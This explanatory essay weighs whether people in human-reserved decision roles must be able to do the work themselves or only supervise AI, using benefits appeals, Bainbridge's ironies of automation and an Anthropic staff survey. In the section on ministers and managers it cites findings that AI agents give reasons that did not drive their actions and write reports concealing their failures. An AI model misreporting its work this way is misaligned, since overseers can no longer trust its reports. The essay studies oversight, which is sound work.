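# Must human deciders be able to do the work themselves, or only supervise the machine that does it?

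## Reserved roles and the two kinds of competence

A human-reserved role is one whose holder, called the decider, must by law or policy be a human who makes or approves a decision. For example, a court ruling needs a judge, the outcome of a benefits appeal needs an officer who answers for it, and a diagnosis needs a doctor's signature, even when a computer has done most of the work leading up to it. The dispute is whether the decider must be able to do the work herself, without the machine, or only to supervise the machine, which means auditing and questioning its work, stopping it when something looks wrong, and passing on doubtful cases.

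Italy covers all three examples in one statute, Law 132 of 2025. As printed in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, the country's official journal, the law lets courts use artificial intelligence but reserves to the judge every decision on what the law means, how it applies, what the evidence proves and what order should follow. Another article treats medical AI as support for diagnosis and treatment and leaves the decision to the medical profession. The article on public administration, which would cover an officer who decides benefits appeals, allows AI to assist but keeps the official solely responsible for the outcome. None of these articles specifies what the judge, the doctor or the official must be able to do without the machine. The article on courts provides for training in artificial intelligence but not in judging, and according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice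 Atlas Italy*, that training is not mandatory.

The appeals officer has a close counterpart in the United States, where the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has some 600,000 disability claims pending. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* describes a July 2026 hearing where Robert Orifici, the department's acting deputy chief information officer, told members of Congress that a trained employee, not AI or automation, decides every claim. Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, objected that losing 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 had made it harder to keep a human in the process. In April, the department's inspector general had reported that 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters left out findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely.

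*As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, published by KSL, is an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. By the department's own count, errors in collecting evidence rose from more than 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. Over the same period, the department expanded its use of a tool that gathers records and summarises medical evidence. It denies that the tool causes errors, and the simultaneous rise does not prove that it does. But if Orifici's account is right, a human decided every one of the affected claims, so having a human decide cannot by itself have been much of a safeguard.

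### Why the question arises

What a decider must be able to do becomes a question only when the machine handles most cases and she reads drafts instead of writing decisions. An officer who decided appeals for ten years may then lose the skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. A successor who starts after the machine is in place may never acquire the skill, which is called never-skilling. Never-skilling is harder to notice because the successor has no earlier, better work to compare with her current work.

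How much this matters depends on whether supervising the machine draws on the same skill as doing the work. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, contends that it often does. It describes the competence to oversee AI as the one that studying with AI is least likely to build, and supports this with four decades of research on automation in aviation, medicine and process control. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) splits what is left for humans into two parts. One is judgement in the economists' sense, knowing what to want and what counts as success, which does not obviously erode when work is handed to a machine. The other is verification competence, the skill of evaluating output, which the paper argues does erode without practice. If that is right, a decider who stops doing the work and only checks it may lose the ability to check it.

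### What each kind of competence can do with one case

Suppose a man loses a disability benefit because an assessor reported that he can walk 200 metres unaided, and he appeals. His file contains the assessor's report, a letter from his doctor about frequent falls, and his wife's diary of those falls. The machine drafts a decision rejecting the appeal.

First-order expertise is enough skill at the task to reach a sound decision without the machine. An officer who has it can set aside the machine's draft, find the rule that applies, decide how far the doctor's letter undermines the assessor's report, and write a decision with reasons. If her answer differs from the draft, she can override it with her own decision.

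Supervisory competence is the skill to audit, question, stop and escalate a machine's work without being able to redo it. An officer with only this skill can notice that the draft never mentions the doctor's letter. She can hold the draft back, ask the machine how it assessed the letter, and send the case to a colleague. But she cannot tell whether the man should win. If the draft had mentioned the letter but given it too little weight, she might have found nothing wrong.

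Some people fall between these descriptions, such as those with what sociologists of science call interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language and reasoning without the ability to practise it. An officer with this expertise could follow an argument between two specialists about the man's falls and ask each a good question, but could not settle the appeal.

Organisations already recruit overseers of both kinds. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the job typically goes either to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template for describing oversight arrangements. Where the overseers are health-care regulators and accreditation bodies, it lists regulatory expertise, audit capability and safety evaluation as their abilities,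 but not the ability to treat patients. That seems reasonable for a regulator, who can withdraw a system's certification but does not sign diagnoses. It is disputed whether those abilities would be enough for a doctor who does.

### Redoing, auditing, questioning, escalating

"Human review" can mean any of four acts, and people arguing about it misunderstand each other when one means redoing the work and another means auditing it.

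Redoing a case means reaching a decision from the file without relying on the draft, then comparing the two. It takes first-order expertise and a lot of time, and it is the only one of the four acts that gives the decider her own answer.

Auditing tests a draft, or a whole batch of drafts, against something outside it. An audit can check whether the rule is still in force, whether the dates add up, whether the reasoning covers every document in the file, and whether the machine rejects appeals from one town twice as often as from the next. An audit is only as good as the independent checks available to it. An independent check is a way to tell whether an output is right without trusting the machine or redoing the work. A calendar is an independent check on a deadline, but nothing comparable exists for how much weight a doctor's letter deserves. *Ascertaining Learning* builds its argument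 on this difference. It holds that overseeing takes little competence where an easy check happens to exist and full competence where none does, and that people are most tempted to trust the machine on the tasks without easy checks.

When the officer questions the machine, she asks for its reasons, the evidence against its conclusion, or the fact that would have changed the result. The answers may reveal confused reasoning, but they come from the machine itself, so a fluent answer is not evidence of a sound decision unless she can test the answer.

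Escalation means sending a doubtful case to another person, panel or procedure instead of deciding it oneself. It can let the officer do without first-order expertise, but only if she doubts the right cases and whoever receives them can decide them.

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems must have the means to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also have the means to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Article 26* requires that overseers have "the necessary competence, training and authority", but does not specify which kind of competence. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets this as requiring the technical knowledge to understand how the system functions, which is knowledge of the machine and not obviously of the task.

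### A thousand appeals a month

An invented case makes the two views easier to compare. An officer must sign 1,000 benefits appeals a month. A machine drafts each decision, and 97% of the drafts are right, meaning that they match the decision a careful panel would reach with the whole file and enough time. The other 30 are wrong, and nothing on the face of a draft shows whether it is right. If the officer works 160 hours a month, she has a little under ten minutes for each appeal.

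If she signs everything unread, 970 people get the right decision and her record looks excellent. To improve on that, she must correct more wrong drafts than she spoils right ones, which is harder than it sounds. If she overrides 60 drafts and only 20 of them were wrong, she corrects 20 appeals and spoils 40, so the number of right decisions falls from 970 to 950.

Those who want first-order expertise would require the officer to be able to decide any of the 1,000 cases from the file alone. They need not require her to redo them all, which at two hours a case would take 2,000 hours, the monthly work of more than twelve officers. A more practical demand is that the agency appoint only people who have learned to decide appeals by hand and keep them in practice, for instance by having the officer decide 20 cases a month before she sees the drafts. This takes her 40 hours and leaves about seven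 minutes for each of the other 980. The practice is meant to keep her able to recognise the wrong drafts among those 980. She will catch very few in the 20 themselves, since 20 cases taken at random contain on average fewer than one wrong draft.

Those who think supervision is enough would require different things of her. She would need to know where the machine tends to fail, run whatever independent checks exist, and look for patterns across the month's drafts. She would also need the power to halt the system and somewhere to send drafts she doubts. Suppose she escalates 50 drafts, including 15 of the 30 wrong ones, and a panel decides all 50 correctly. The number of correct decisions rises to 985, and the other 15 wrong ones go out over her signature. The panel spends 100 hours on the escalated drafts, at two hours a case, and its members need first-order expertise.

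Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, and the officer has it over all 1,000 appeals. Real authority is actual control over the outcome, and economists have built formal models of how someone can have one without the other. An officer who rubber-stamps, approving the machine's output without any judgement that could have changed it, keeps formal authority but loses real authority. Rubber-stamping is hard to spot from the outside because a perfect officer would approve 970 of these drafts and a rubber-stamping officer would approve all 1,000, a difference of only three percentage points. An officer who overrode 30 drafts at random would have the same approval rate as the perfect one.

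### Oversight and control

The officer's ten minutes of work differ in kind from what an inspector might do with the same files a year later. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight and call the two together "supervision". In their usage, control happens before or during operation and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight either happens after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and it mostly serves to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives against future ones. They add that oversight can prevent harm only if it has some control to act through.

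They count the right to appeal an automated judgement to a human as remedial oversight. The officer's position is more awkward. Her office exists to correct earlier refusals, so it oversees the first decision. But she signs the appeal decision before it takes effect, so she is a control on the machine's draft. Manheim and Homewood discuss a similar ambiguity in a factory, where a human quality inspector can be described as overseeing an automated line or as part of it, and they think management has to choose and document its choice. For the officer, the practical difference is time. A control must work in minutes, before the decision goes out, while oversight can reopen a sample of cases later and spend a day on each, although by then a claimant may have gone months without money.

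Control and oversight both depend on the ability to detect failures, and Manheim and Homewood distinguish two reasons a reviewer may miss one. The first is ordinary human fallibility, and further review can reduce the errors it causes. The second is that she lacks the understanding needed to find that type of failure. They hold that further review does not help in this case, though a second reviewer who has the understanding presumably would. They also list skill atrophy, boredom and alert fatigue among the ways human control fails.

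When nothing better is available, they suggest a rough measure, coverage × detection × remediation. If each is read as a share, coverage is the part of the output that someone checks, detection is the part of the errors there that the reviewer spots, and remediation is the part of the spotted errors that get corrected. The officer in the escalation example checks everything, spots half the errors and has all of those corrected, so the measure is 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, or 15 of the 30 errors. If she had time to read only 400 drafts and still spotted half the errors in them, it would be 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2, or 6 of the 30. The measure does not count correct drafts that a reviewer makes worse.

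*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) instead defines an overseer as someone who can step in but is not a necessary link in each decision, whereas the holder of a reserved role is such a link. The paper warns that a human in the chain who does little more than rubber-stamp the output provides no meaningful oversight, and that a capable overseer outside the chain may protect people better.

### Where the views part

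The main disagreement is over whether someone who could not have produced the right answer can recognise a wrong one. Much of that depends on how many of the 30 wrong drafts have a fault that an independent check would expose, like the missing letter, and how many are wrong only in the weighing. People also disagree about whether supervisory competence can last in people who never do the work, or fades along with the skill it was supposed to replace. If most officers only supervise, how many people must still be able to decide the cases they escalate, and where will those people get their practice? The lost skill may also not be worth the effort of keeping, if it is like navigation by the stars, which instruments have made unnecessary for most voyages. Finally, the two sides do not always want the same thing from a reserved role. An officer who adds nothing to the machine's 970 has failed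 if the role exists to get more appeals right. But if it exists so that a person has her own reasons for a decision she answers for, she might still be doing her job, provided she could have reached the decision herself.

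## The case that the decider must be able to do the work

*The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes judging a human in the loop by whether that person "could still do the job without the AI". Those who want first-order expertise would require everyone in a reserved role, including the appeals officer, to meet that standard.

Four arguments support requiring the decider to be able to do the work. They concern noticing errors, taking over from the machine, having one's own view, and judging matters that no rule settles. Each has its own premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

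### Noticing an error

Researchers disagree about what oversight is, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that they agree spotting and correcting mistakes is a crucial part of it. The detection argument is that a wrong draft looks much like a right one, so an officer notices an error only when the draft conflicts with something she already expects. Where no independent check is available, as with how much weight to give a doctor's letter, she has to rely on her own judgment. Without that judgment she will miss errors in how the draft weighs the evidence, and if she has it, she can already do much of the work of deciding the appeal.

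*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. Oversight failed even though people ran tests and inspected outputs, because they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. This is good evidence that checking can feel thorough and find nothing, but it does not show that being able to write the code would have helped.

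For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) spent time in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on its ordinary analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. An agent's figures fell within the tolerance the team had set, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the team went back through the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speeds happened to be close to the average. The laboratory's rule is to compute a figure for each fly and then average them. An appeal can also be decided correctly for a bad reason, and the same reasoning may then produce the wrong decision for the next claimant.

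Ryo, the lead researcher, described another error, which occurs because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. Every label shifts by one video frame, but the code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible. He could suspect such mistakes because he knew how the analysis ought to go. One of his quick checks relied on the fact that a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the two lines on his plot should rise and fall in opposition. Someone who has never analysed fly data could learn that check in a minute, but only someone who knows the work would think of it, and it would not have revealed the one-frame shift.

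### Taking over: Bainbridge's ironies

Once the decider has found an error, somebody must produce the right answer. The classic argument about this is in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses operators in process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her sense of an irony as a solution that expands a problem instead of removing it.

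She begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate him. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. The operator must monitor the automatic system, and when it goes wrong he must take over or call someone more experienced.

An operator who takes over from a machine needs skill at the controls. An experienced operator changes a process with few actions, and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. This skill deteriorates without use, so someone who ran a plant by hand for years and then watched a machine run it may be inexperienced again. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge concludes that the operator needs to be "more rather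 than less skilled" than average.

The operator must also diagnose the fault, which takes knowledge. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and Bainbridge holds that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practice gives learners nothing to attach the knowledge to. Bainbridge describes never-skilling without using the term when she reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of their former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

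Bainbridge thinks it is harder than it seems for an operator to simply watch and raise the alarm when something looks wrong. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The system therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Calling the supervisor does not solve it either, since he cannot take over unless he has kept up his own knowledge and practice. The same would be true of a panel that receives escalated appeals.

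Both sides can claim Bainbridge's next remark, that the operator who monitors the computer has an impossible task. The plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check that it is working. If the decisions can be fully specified, a computer makes them faster than a person, takes more into account and applies more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can monitor its decisions only "at some meta-level", by asking whether they are acceptable. Bainbridge then asks whose decision should prevail if the owners chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

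Those who want deciders to have first-order expertise can argue from this that a person with no idea of the right answer cannot judge what is "acceptable". But the task is just as impossible for a skilled operator, because the computer works too fast and considers too many things. An advocate of supervision can therefore read the passage as conceding that where a machine outperforms everyone, humans can contribute only meta-level judgement. How far either reading applies to an appeals office depends on whether its decisions can be fully specified, and the weight given to a doctor's letter probably cannot be.

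Most of Bainbridge's remedies are ways to preserve the operator's skill. She suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice if that idea seems laughable. Where the operator must follow the computer's decisions in detail, she thinks the computer should use methods and a pace the operator can follow, even if this is somewhat less efficient. She adds that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most operator training.

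The argument applies to the appeals officer only if her agency lets the machine finish the routine appeals and sends her only the difficult ones. She would then face contested medical evidence without having decided the simple cases from which officers learn. Unlike the plant operator, she does have time. Bainbridge ends by observing that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and the officer can leave a file until the morning or ask for another medical report. However, she cannot acquire knowledge overnight if it develops only through use.

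### Forming a view before reading the draft

The argument from independence would apply even if all 1,000 drafts were right, with no errors to detect and no need to take over, because it concerns whose judgement the decision expresses. It assumes that a law reserving a decision for a human requires that person's judgement as well as their signature, and that people who read a recommendation first tend to adopt it. Only someone who can work from the file can form a view before reading the draft, so a decider who can't do this can only ratify the draft.

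Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research on anchoring bias to support the second assumption. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. One remedy they list is to have the person record a view before seeing the machine's recommendation, which also leaves a trail for later audit. An officer who can only supervise the machine would have little to record beyond a guess. Her approval would then risk becoming a gate that opens routinely, as *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes.

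European data protection law gives the argument some support. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and according to the World Economic Forum article, regulators do not accept that a token human review satisfies the rule. They want the reviewer to have the power to reverse the decision and the knowledge to assess all the relevant evidence. That ability to assess the evidence is much closer to first-order expertise than the unspecified "competence" in the EU's AI Act.

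However, someone who can do the work may still defer to the machine. The same article mentions flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors at rates of around 55%, in scenarios where they could have found the information needed to catch the problem. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, also cite research in which experts followed bad advice from decision aids and neither training nor instructions prevented it. An officer who could decide the appeal herself but always reads the draft first may be little more independent than one who could not. So the argument supports requiring her to decide the case before reading the draft as much as it supports requiring skill, and at two hours a case she can do that for only a small share of her 1,000 appeals.

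### Judgement that cannot be written down

Some skills consist largely of knowledge that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, uses the Greek word *metis* for this knowledge and distinguishes two kinds. Operational metis is familiarity with a particular system, and machines can gradually absorb it. Constitutive metis is knowledge that people destroy by trying to formalise it. Li's main example is an oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old with stage III lung cancer whose family is divided over the goals of care. The oncologist needs to understand, for instance, whether a daughter who insists on aggressive treatment is expressing the patient's wishes or her own grief. On Li's account, that knowledge does not exist before the conversation with the family, so nobody could have entered it into a machine.

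Li argues that in such work, reviewing a recommendation turns into doing the task. To tell whether a treatment plan suits this patient, the doctor has to make the judgement again, after the system has presented the matter as settled, with less information than she needs and under institutional pressure to agree. Li would therefore put the human "in the lead", with AI supplying analysis and drafts, and keep after-the-fact review for well-structured tasks with clear measures of success.

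Li argues from social theory and cases rather than from an experiment. One case is IBM's Watson for Oncology. Oncologists rejected its recommendations up to half the time because the recommendations didn't account for things such as other illnesses, local drug supply or patients' preferences. The oncologists noticed these problems because they knew how to plan treatment. A layman could have noticed some of them too, since a patient who wants to wait and watch can tell that a plan for chemotherapy ignores his preference.

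Li's own sorting of tasks also narrows the conclusion. Li counts treatment planning and sentencing as metis, but not classifying radiology images, so a doctor who signs off a scan might not need to be able to read it unaided. Li also wants a named human wherever the law requires someone to answer for the result, such as on a routine tax return, which somebody must sign under penalty of perjury. Many people who sign one could not have prepared it, so accountability in such cases does not require the ability to do the work.

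### The paradox of supervision at Anthropic

Engineers who supervise AI every day have raised the same worry about themselves. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Staff reported using Claude, the company's AI model, in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to it (Anthropic, 2025). The rest needed supervision. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that may atrophy from overusing it.

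One employee worried less about losing skills for their own sake than about no longer being able to use AI safely. A senior engineer mainly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like. They had developed that sense by writing software the hard way, and thought someone starting a career would need to make a deliberate effort to develop it. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that only an experienced person would have recognised as dangerous. Some staff occasionally did tasks by hand that they knew Claude could do, to stay sharp.

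Others thought the loss did not matter. One said their skills were certainly atrophying but could come back if needed, and that they no longer needed them. Another objected to the phrase "getting rusty" because it assumes that coding will some day go back to the way it was. Some compared the change to earlier moves to higher-level programming languages, which freed programmers from managing memory, although one noted that most engineers lost a deep understanding of memory in the process.

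Staff also differed over where to use Claude. Some kept to work they knew so that they could verify the output, and others used it for work they could not do themselves. A backend engineer used it to build a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers, and admitted that they could not have built it alone. This is a problem for the strict view that the decider must be able to do the work, although the designers could judge the interface expertly even if the engineer could not.

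The transcripts show people stepping in less often. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, and human turns per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the tasks became harder. Either weaker supervision or improvements in the machine could explain the change.

The survey has weaknesses, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. Employees answered under their own names about their employer's product. About half responded to posts on internal channels, and the rest to direct messages, which had a 31% response rate. Nobody tested their coding ability or counted the errors they missed, so the survey shows that practitioners worry about losing skills but doesn't measure whether they have lost any. Shen and Tamkin's trial provides more direct evidence because it tested how AI assistance affects people learning a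 programming library.

### Oversight that wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, a person who approves an AI agent's actions must assess each decision point as a task expert while keeping track of the agent's plan and what it has already done. Long use of AI erodes the ability to do this, and newcomers may never develop it. They add that developers often train AI systems on human approval and that a tired overseer approves whatever reads fluently, so a system may come to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Similarly, an agency that judged its appeal-drafting machine by how rarely officers overrode it would favour drafts that are hard to object to, whether or not they are right.

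They anticipate the reply that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a plan of many steps. To those who expect better explanations to solve the problem, they say that explanations can be wrong, can anchor the reader, and depend on the same capacities that AI use wears down. They argue for a position but do not test it, and their evidence includes self-reports from developers and a brain-activity study of people writing essays, neither of which is close to a person deciding appeals over several years.

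Their remedies include regular work without AI and a rule that overseers have the expertise to evaluate the output. They also include rest breaks, rotation between tasks, and known errors that managers plant in the machine's output to see whether reviewers catch them. The three point out that this second group of measures does not depend on the overseer's judgement in the moment. Someone who thinks deciders need only be competent to supervise could adopt these measures unchanged.

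Passi and Singh likewise ask organisations to assign oversight only together with the time, training, authority and domain expertise that make intervention meaningful. In high-stakes settings, they want organisations to identify the expertise needed to judge whether an agent's work still meets the standards of the field. That is a little less than being able to do the work, and they allow that a novice user may need automated alerts and simplified summaries where an expert needs detailed records. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two works are not independent.

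### Whether anyone can afford it

Keeping up a skill that a machine makes redundant on most days costs money. In the example, the officer spends a quarter of her month deciding appeals by hand, and that work will directly catch almost no errors. An agency with a backlog will want to cut it.

Gan and Gan show why cutting practice can be rational. In their model, an automated checker and human reviewers look for the same errors, human skill fades without practice, and an organisation decides how much practice to pay for. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working. In their numerical illustration, a better checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% of errors. The organisation then keeps no routine practice, and when the checker first fails, the organisation's reviewers detect only 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% in an organisation with a weaker checker.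 The managers in the model foresee this but still cut practice because it costs more than it is worth to them.

Requiring the skill anyway can raise costs. In the same illustration, an organisation that bears the full harm of its errors and has the best checker must spend about 15% more to guarantee that its people detect at least half of all errors during any interruption. With the weaker checkers, the guarantee costs nothing extra. These numbers come from assumed values and are not estimates for any real agency.

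Retraining people once the trouble starts is no substitute for having enough skill beforehand. If training takes four periods to work and people lose 10% of their skill in each, an organisation must start with 1.372 times the skill it needs, which falls to the required level after three rounds of loss. Reviewers can compensate by flagging more drafts. If they raise their false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, detection at the start of the interruption rises from 21.5% to 50.6% without any added skill. But the appeals officer would then hold back about 190 sound drafts a month instead of about 50, and someone would have to be able to decide them.

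Some regulators already require regular practice. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Both rules take up a smaller share of working time than a quarter of an officer's month. Gan and Gan point out that the practice need not be live work if exercises teach the same thing. An agency could give its officers closed appeals that a careful panel has already decided, which would also provide the feedback that Bainbridge thought essential.

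Some agencies need an emergency reserve of staff less than a reactor does. If such an agency's drafting machine stops for a week, the files can wait, though the delay does claimants some harm. The agency therefore has less reason to keep officers ready to take over, but just as much reason to have officers who can recognise the 30 wrong drafts in an ordinary month.

### Whether it disqualifies ministers and managers

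Another objection is that the requirement would rule out nearly everyone in authority. A health minister approves a vaccination programme without being able to run a clinical trial, and a hospital manager oversees surgeons without being able to operate. Several of Anthropic's engineers have already described themselves as managers of AI agents, and it is not obvious why managing machines should require an ability to do the work that managing people does not.

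Those who think deciders must be able to do the work themselves reply that the minister has powers over her officials that nobody has over a machine. She can question an official, who knows something about why he gave his advice and may lose his career if he lies about it. A machine's account of itself is weaker evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite findings that agents give reasons that did not drive their actions and write reports that conceal their failures. Passi and Singh think that asking an agent to describe its own behaviour is a poor substitute for an audit and may be harmful.

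Officials can be punished, but no one can dock a machine's pay or strike it off a professional register. An agency whose officers cannot work without the machine also cannot credibly threaten to stop using it. The blame falls on the officer instead. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the responsibility for failures that others helped cause.

Finally, if the minister doubts one epidemiologist, she can ask another who trained elsewhere and would be glad to prove the first one wrong. But a second copy of the same machine may make the same mistake as the first.

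Some of the differences count against this reply. An agency can put the same question to a machine a thousand times, changing one fact each time, which a minister cannot do with her adviser. Officials also slant their accounts. And if rival experts are what keep the minister in control, she needs access to experts but need not be one herself. A defender can still say that the officer's job is different, because the officer weighs the case while the minister mostly decides what to aim for. The requirement would then apply to judges, appeals officers and treating doctors, and to whoever receives the cases they escalate, but not to the people who run courts, agencies and hospitals.

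## The case that supervisory competence is enough

If a health minister can control work that she could not do herself, perhaps an appeals officer can control a drafting machine without being able to decide an appeal. People who hold this view think the officer needs as much skill as before, but of a different kind, like that of a good manager whose staff know more than he does. They think she should spend her time instructing the machine, testing it, stopping it and calling in other people. The view is strongest where the machine is more accurate than the officer, because her own answer is then a poor standard for judging a draft.

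### The supervisor's tasks

Engineers have studied such work for decades under the name of supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a US National Research Council workshop about people who direct aircraft, power stations and similar systems through a computer. The name comes from an analogy between the computer and a human supervisor's staff, who turn general directions into detailed actions and send back summaries of the results.

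The 1984 report divides the supervisor's work into a cycle of five tasks: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. The appeals officer would plan by deciding which kinds of appeal the machine may draft, and instruct it to address, say, every medical document in the file. She would monitor the drafts as they arrive, intervene by holding one back or halting the system, and use each month's mistakes to change the next month's plan. In *Automation*, a short statement about his field, Sheridan makes diagnosing problems a separate task and compares studying these tasks to studying management.

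Supervisors do the work by hand only in the intervening stage of the cycle, which includes manual action in an emergency. In the nuclear power stations of 1984, automatic safeguards responded to the most extreme faults, but operators had to follow up, and they had to manage lesser faults entirely themselves. An appeals officer's files can wait, so she can leave such work to somebody else. Some interventions also take very little skill. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

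They accept that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even when she has the information. They want designers to make up for this with a system that, ideally, shows her the information she needs for a decision and no more, alerts her to possible trouble, and sets out the likely results of each option. So what an officer must know depends partly on what the machine shows her. If each draft came with a list of the documents in the file and the paragraph that deals with each, someone without medical or legal training could see that the draft left out the doctor's letter.

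Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, an essay on developments up to 1985, suggests that the last human role may be deciding what is good and what is not. That role fits the minister better than the officer, whose job is mostly to apply legislation that has already settled most of what the benefit is for.

*The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* describes the supervisor as working through "a talented assistant", and points out that she must estimate the state of the system before she can decide whether it needs her help. For the officer, that means judging how much to trust a draft she could not have written. People can trust the machine too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 finding that relatively inexperienced operators may choose a computer's help even when the evidence shows that they do the task better and faster themselves.

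### Reasons to trust an expert

Philosophers have asked the same question about human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a layperson who must choose between two experts who disagree, on a subject where she has no reliable opinion and no time to form one. John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have her own reasons to think the expert's are good.

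The supervisory view depends on this distinction. On this view, the officer can be justified in signing a rejection even if she cannot say how much weight the doctor's letter deserves, as long as she has good grounds to think the draft weighs it correctly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* criticizes Goldman's approach but agrees that a layperson who tries to settle the issue herself, instead of assessing the experts, is very unlikely to succeed.

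Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He had human experts in mind, and he defines an expert partly by her true beliefs. Whether a machine has beliefs need not matter here, since *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes newer definitions on which an expert is whoever has the capacity to help laypeople cognitively.

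The officer can rarely judge a draft's argument directly, because a layperson cannot check whether much of it is true. Goldman thinks a layperson can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never answers, that is some sign that the first knows more. An agency could have one system argue for the man's appeal and another against it, and the officer could notice if a point about his falls went unanswered. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may reflect only debating skill or coaching. Such answers are even weaker evidence of knowledge when they come from a machine.

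**Agreement.** Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement may be worth nothing. Suppose X believes a claim H, and the layperson learns that Y believes it too. By Bayes' rule, which says how much new evidence should change a probability, Y's agreement supports H further only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false).

A guru's blind follower always agrees, whether the guru is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence, however reliable the guru is. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 80% of the time, if he agrees equally often when the guru is right and when the guru is wrong.

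A second copy of the drafting machine is much like the blind follower, but a system that another firm built from different data may not be. If such a system agrees with 97% of the sound drafts and half of the wrong ones, then over a month it disagrees with about 29 of the 970 sound drafts and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The officer can send those 44 drafts to the panel, where about a third will turn out to be wrong, compared with 3% of drafts overall. She has then found half the errors without judging any case herself. But if both systems learned from much the same material, the second might agree with wrong drafts as often as with sound ones, and the drafts it disagreed with would be no more likely to be wrong than a random selection.

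Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, since established experts grant it to people who have mastered what they consider the basic methods and facts of the field. Independent testers can certify a machine too. A doctor who has passed her examinations can presumably handle similar cases that the examiners left out, but a machine may handle hard cases and fail at easier ones, so its test results may give the officer little evidence about how it will handle cases unlike those in the test.

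Goldman illustrates how interests can affect experts with a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Although a drafting machine earns no fee, its supplier does, and an agency with a backlog wants to believe that the drafts are good. The officer can at least find out who measured the machine's accuracy and who paid for the testing.

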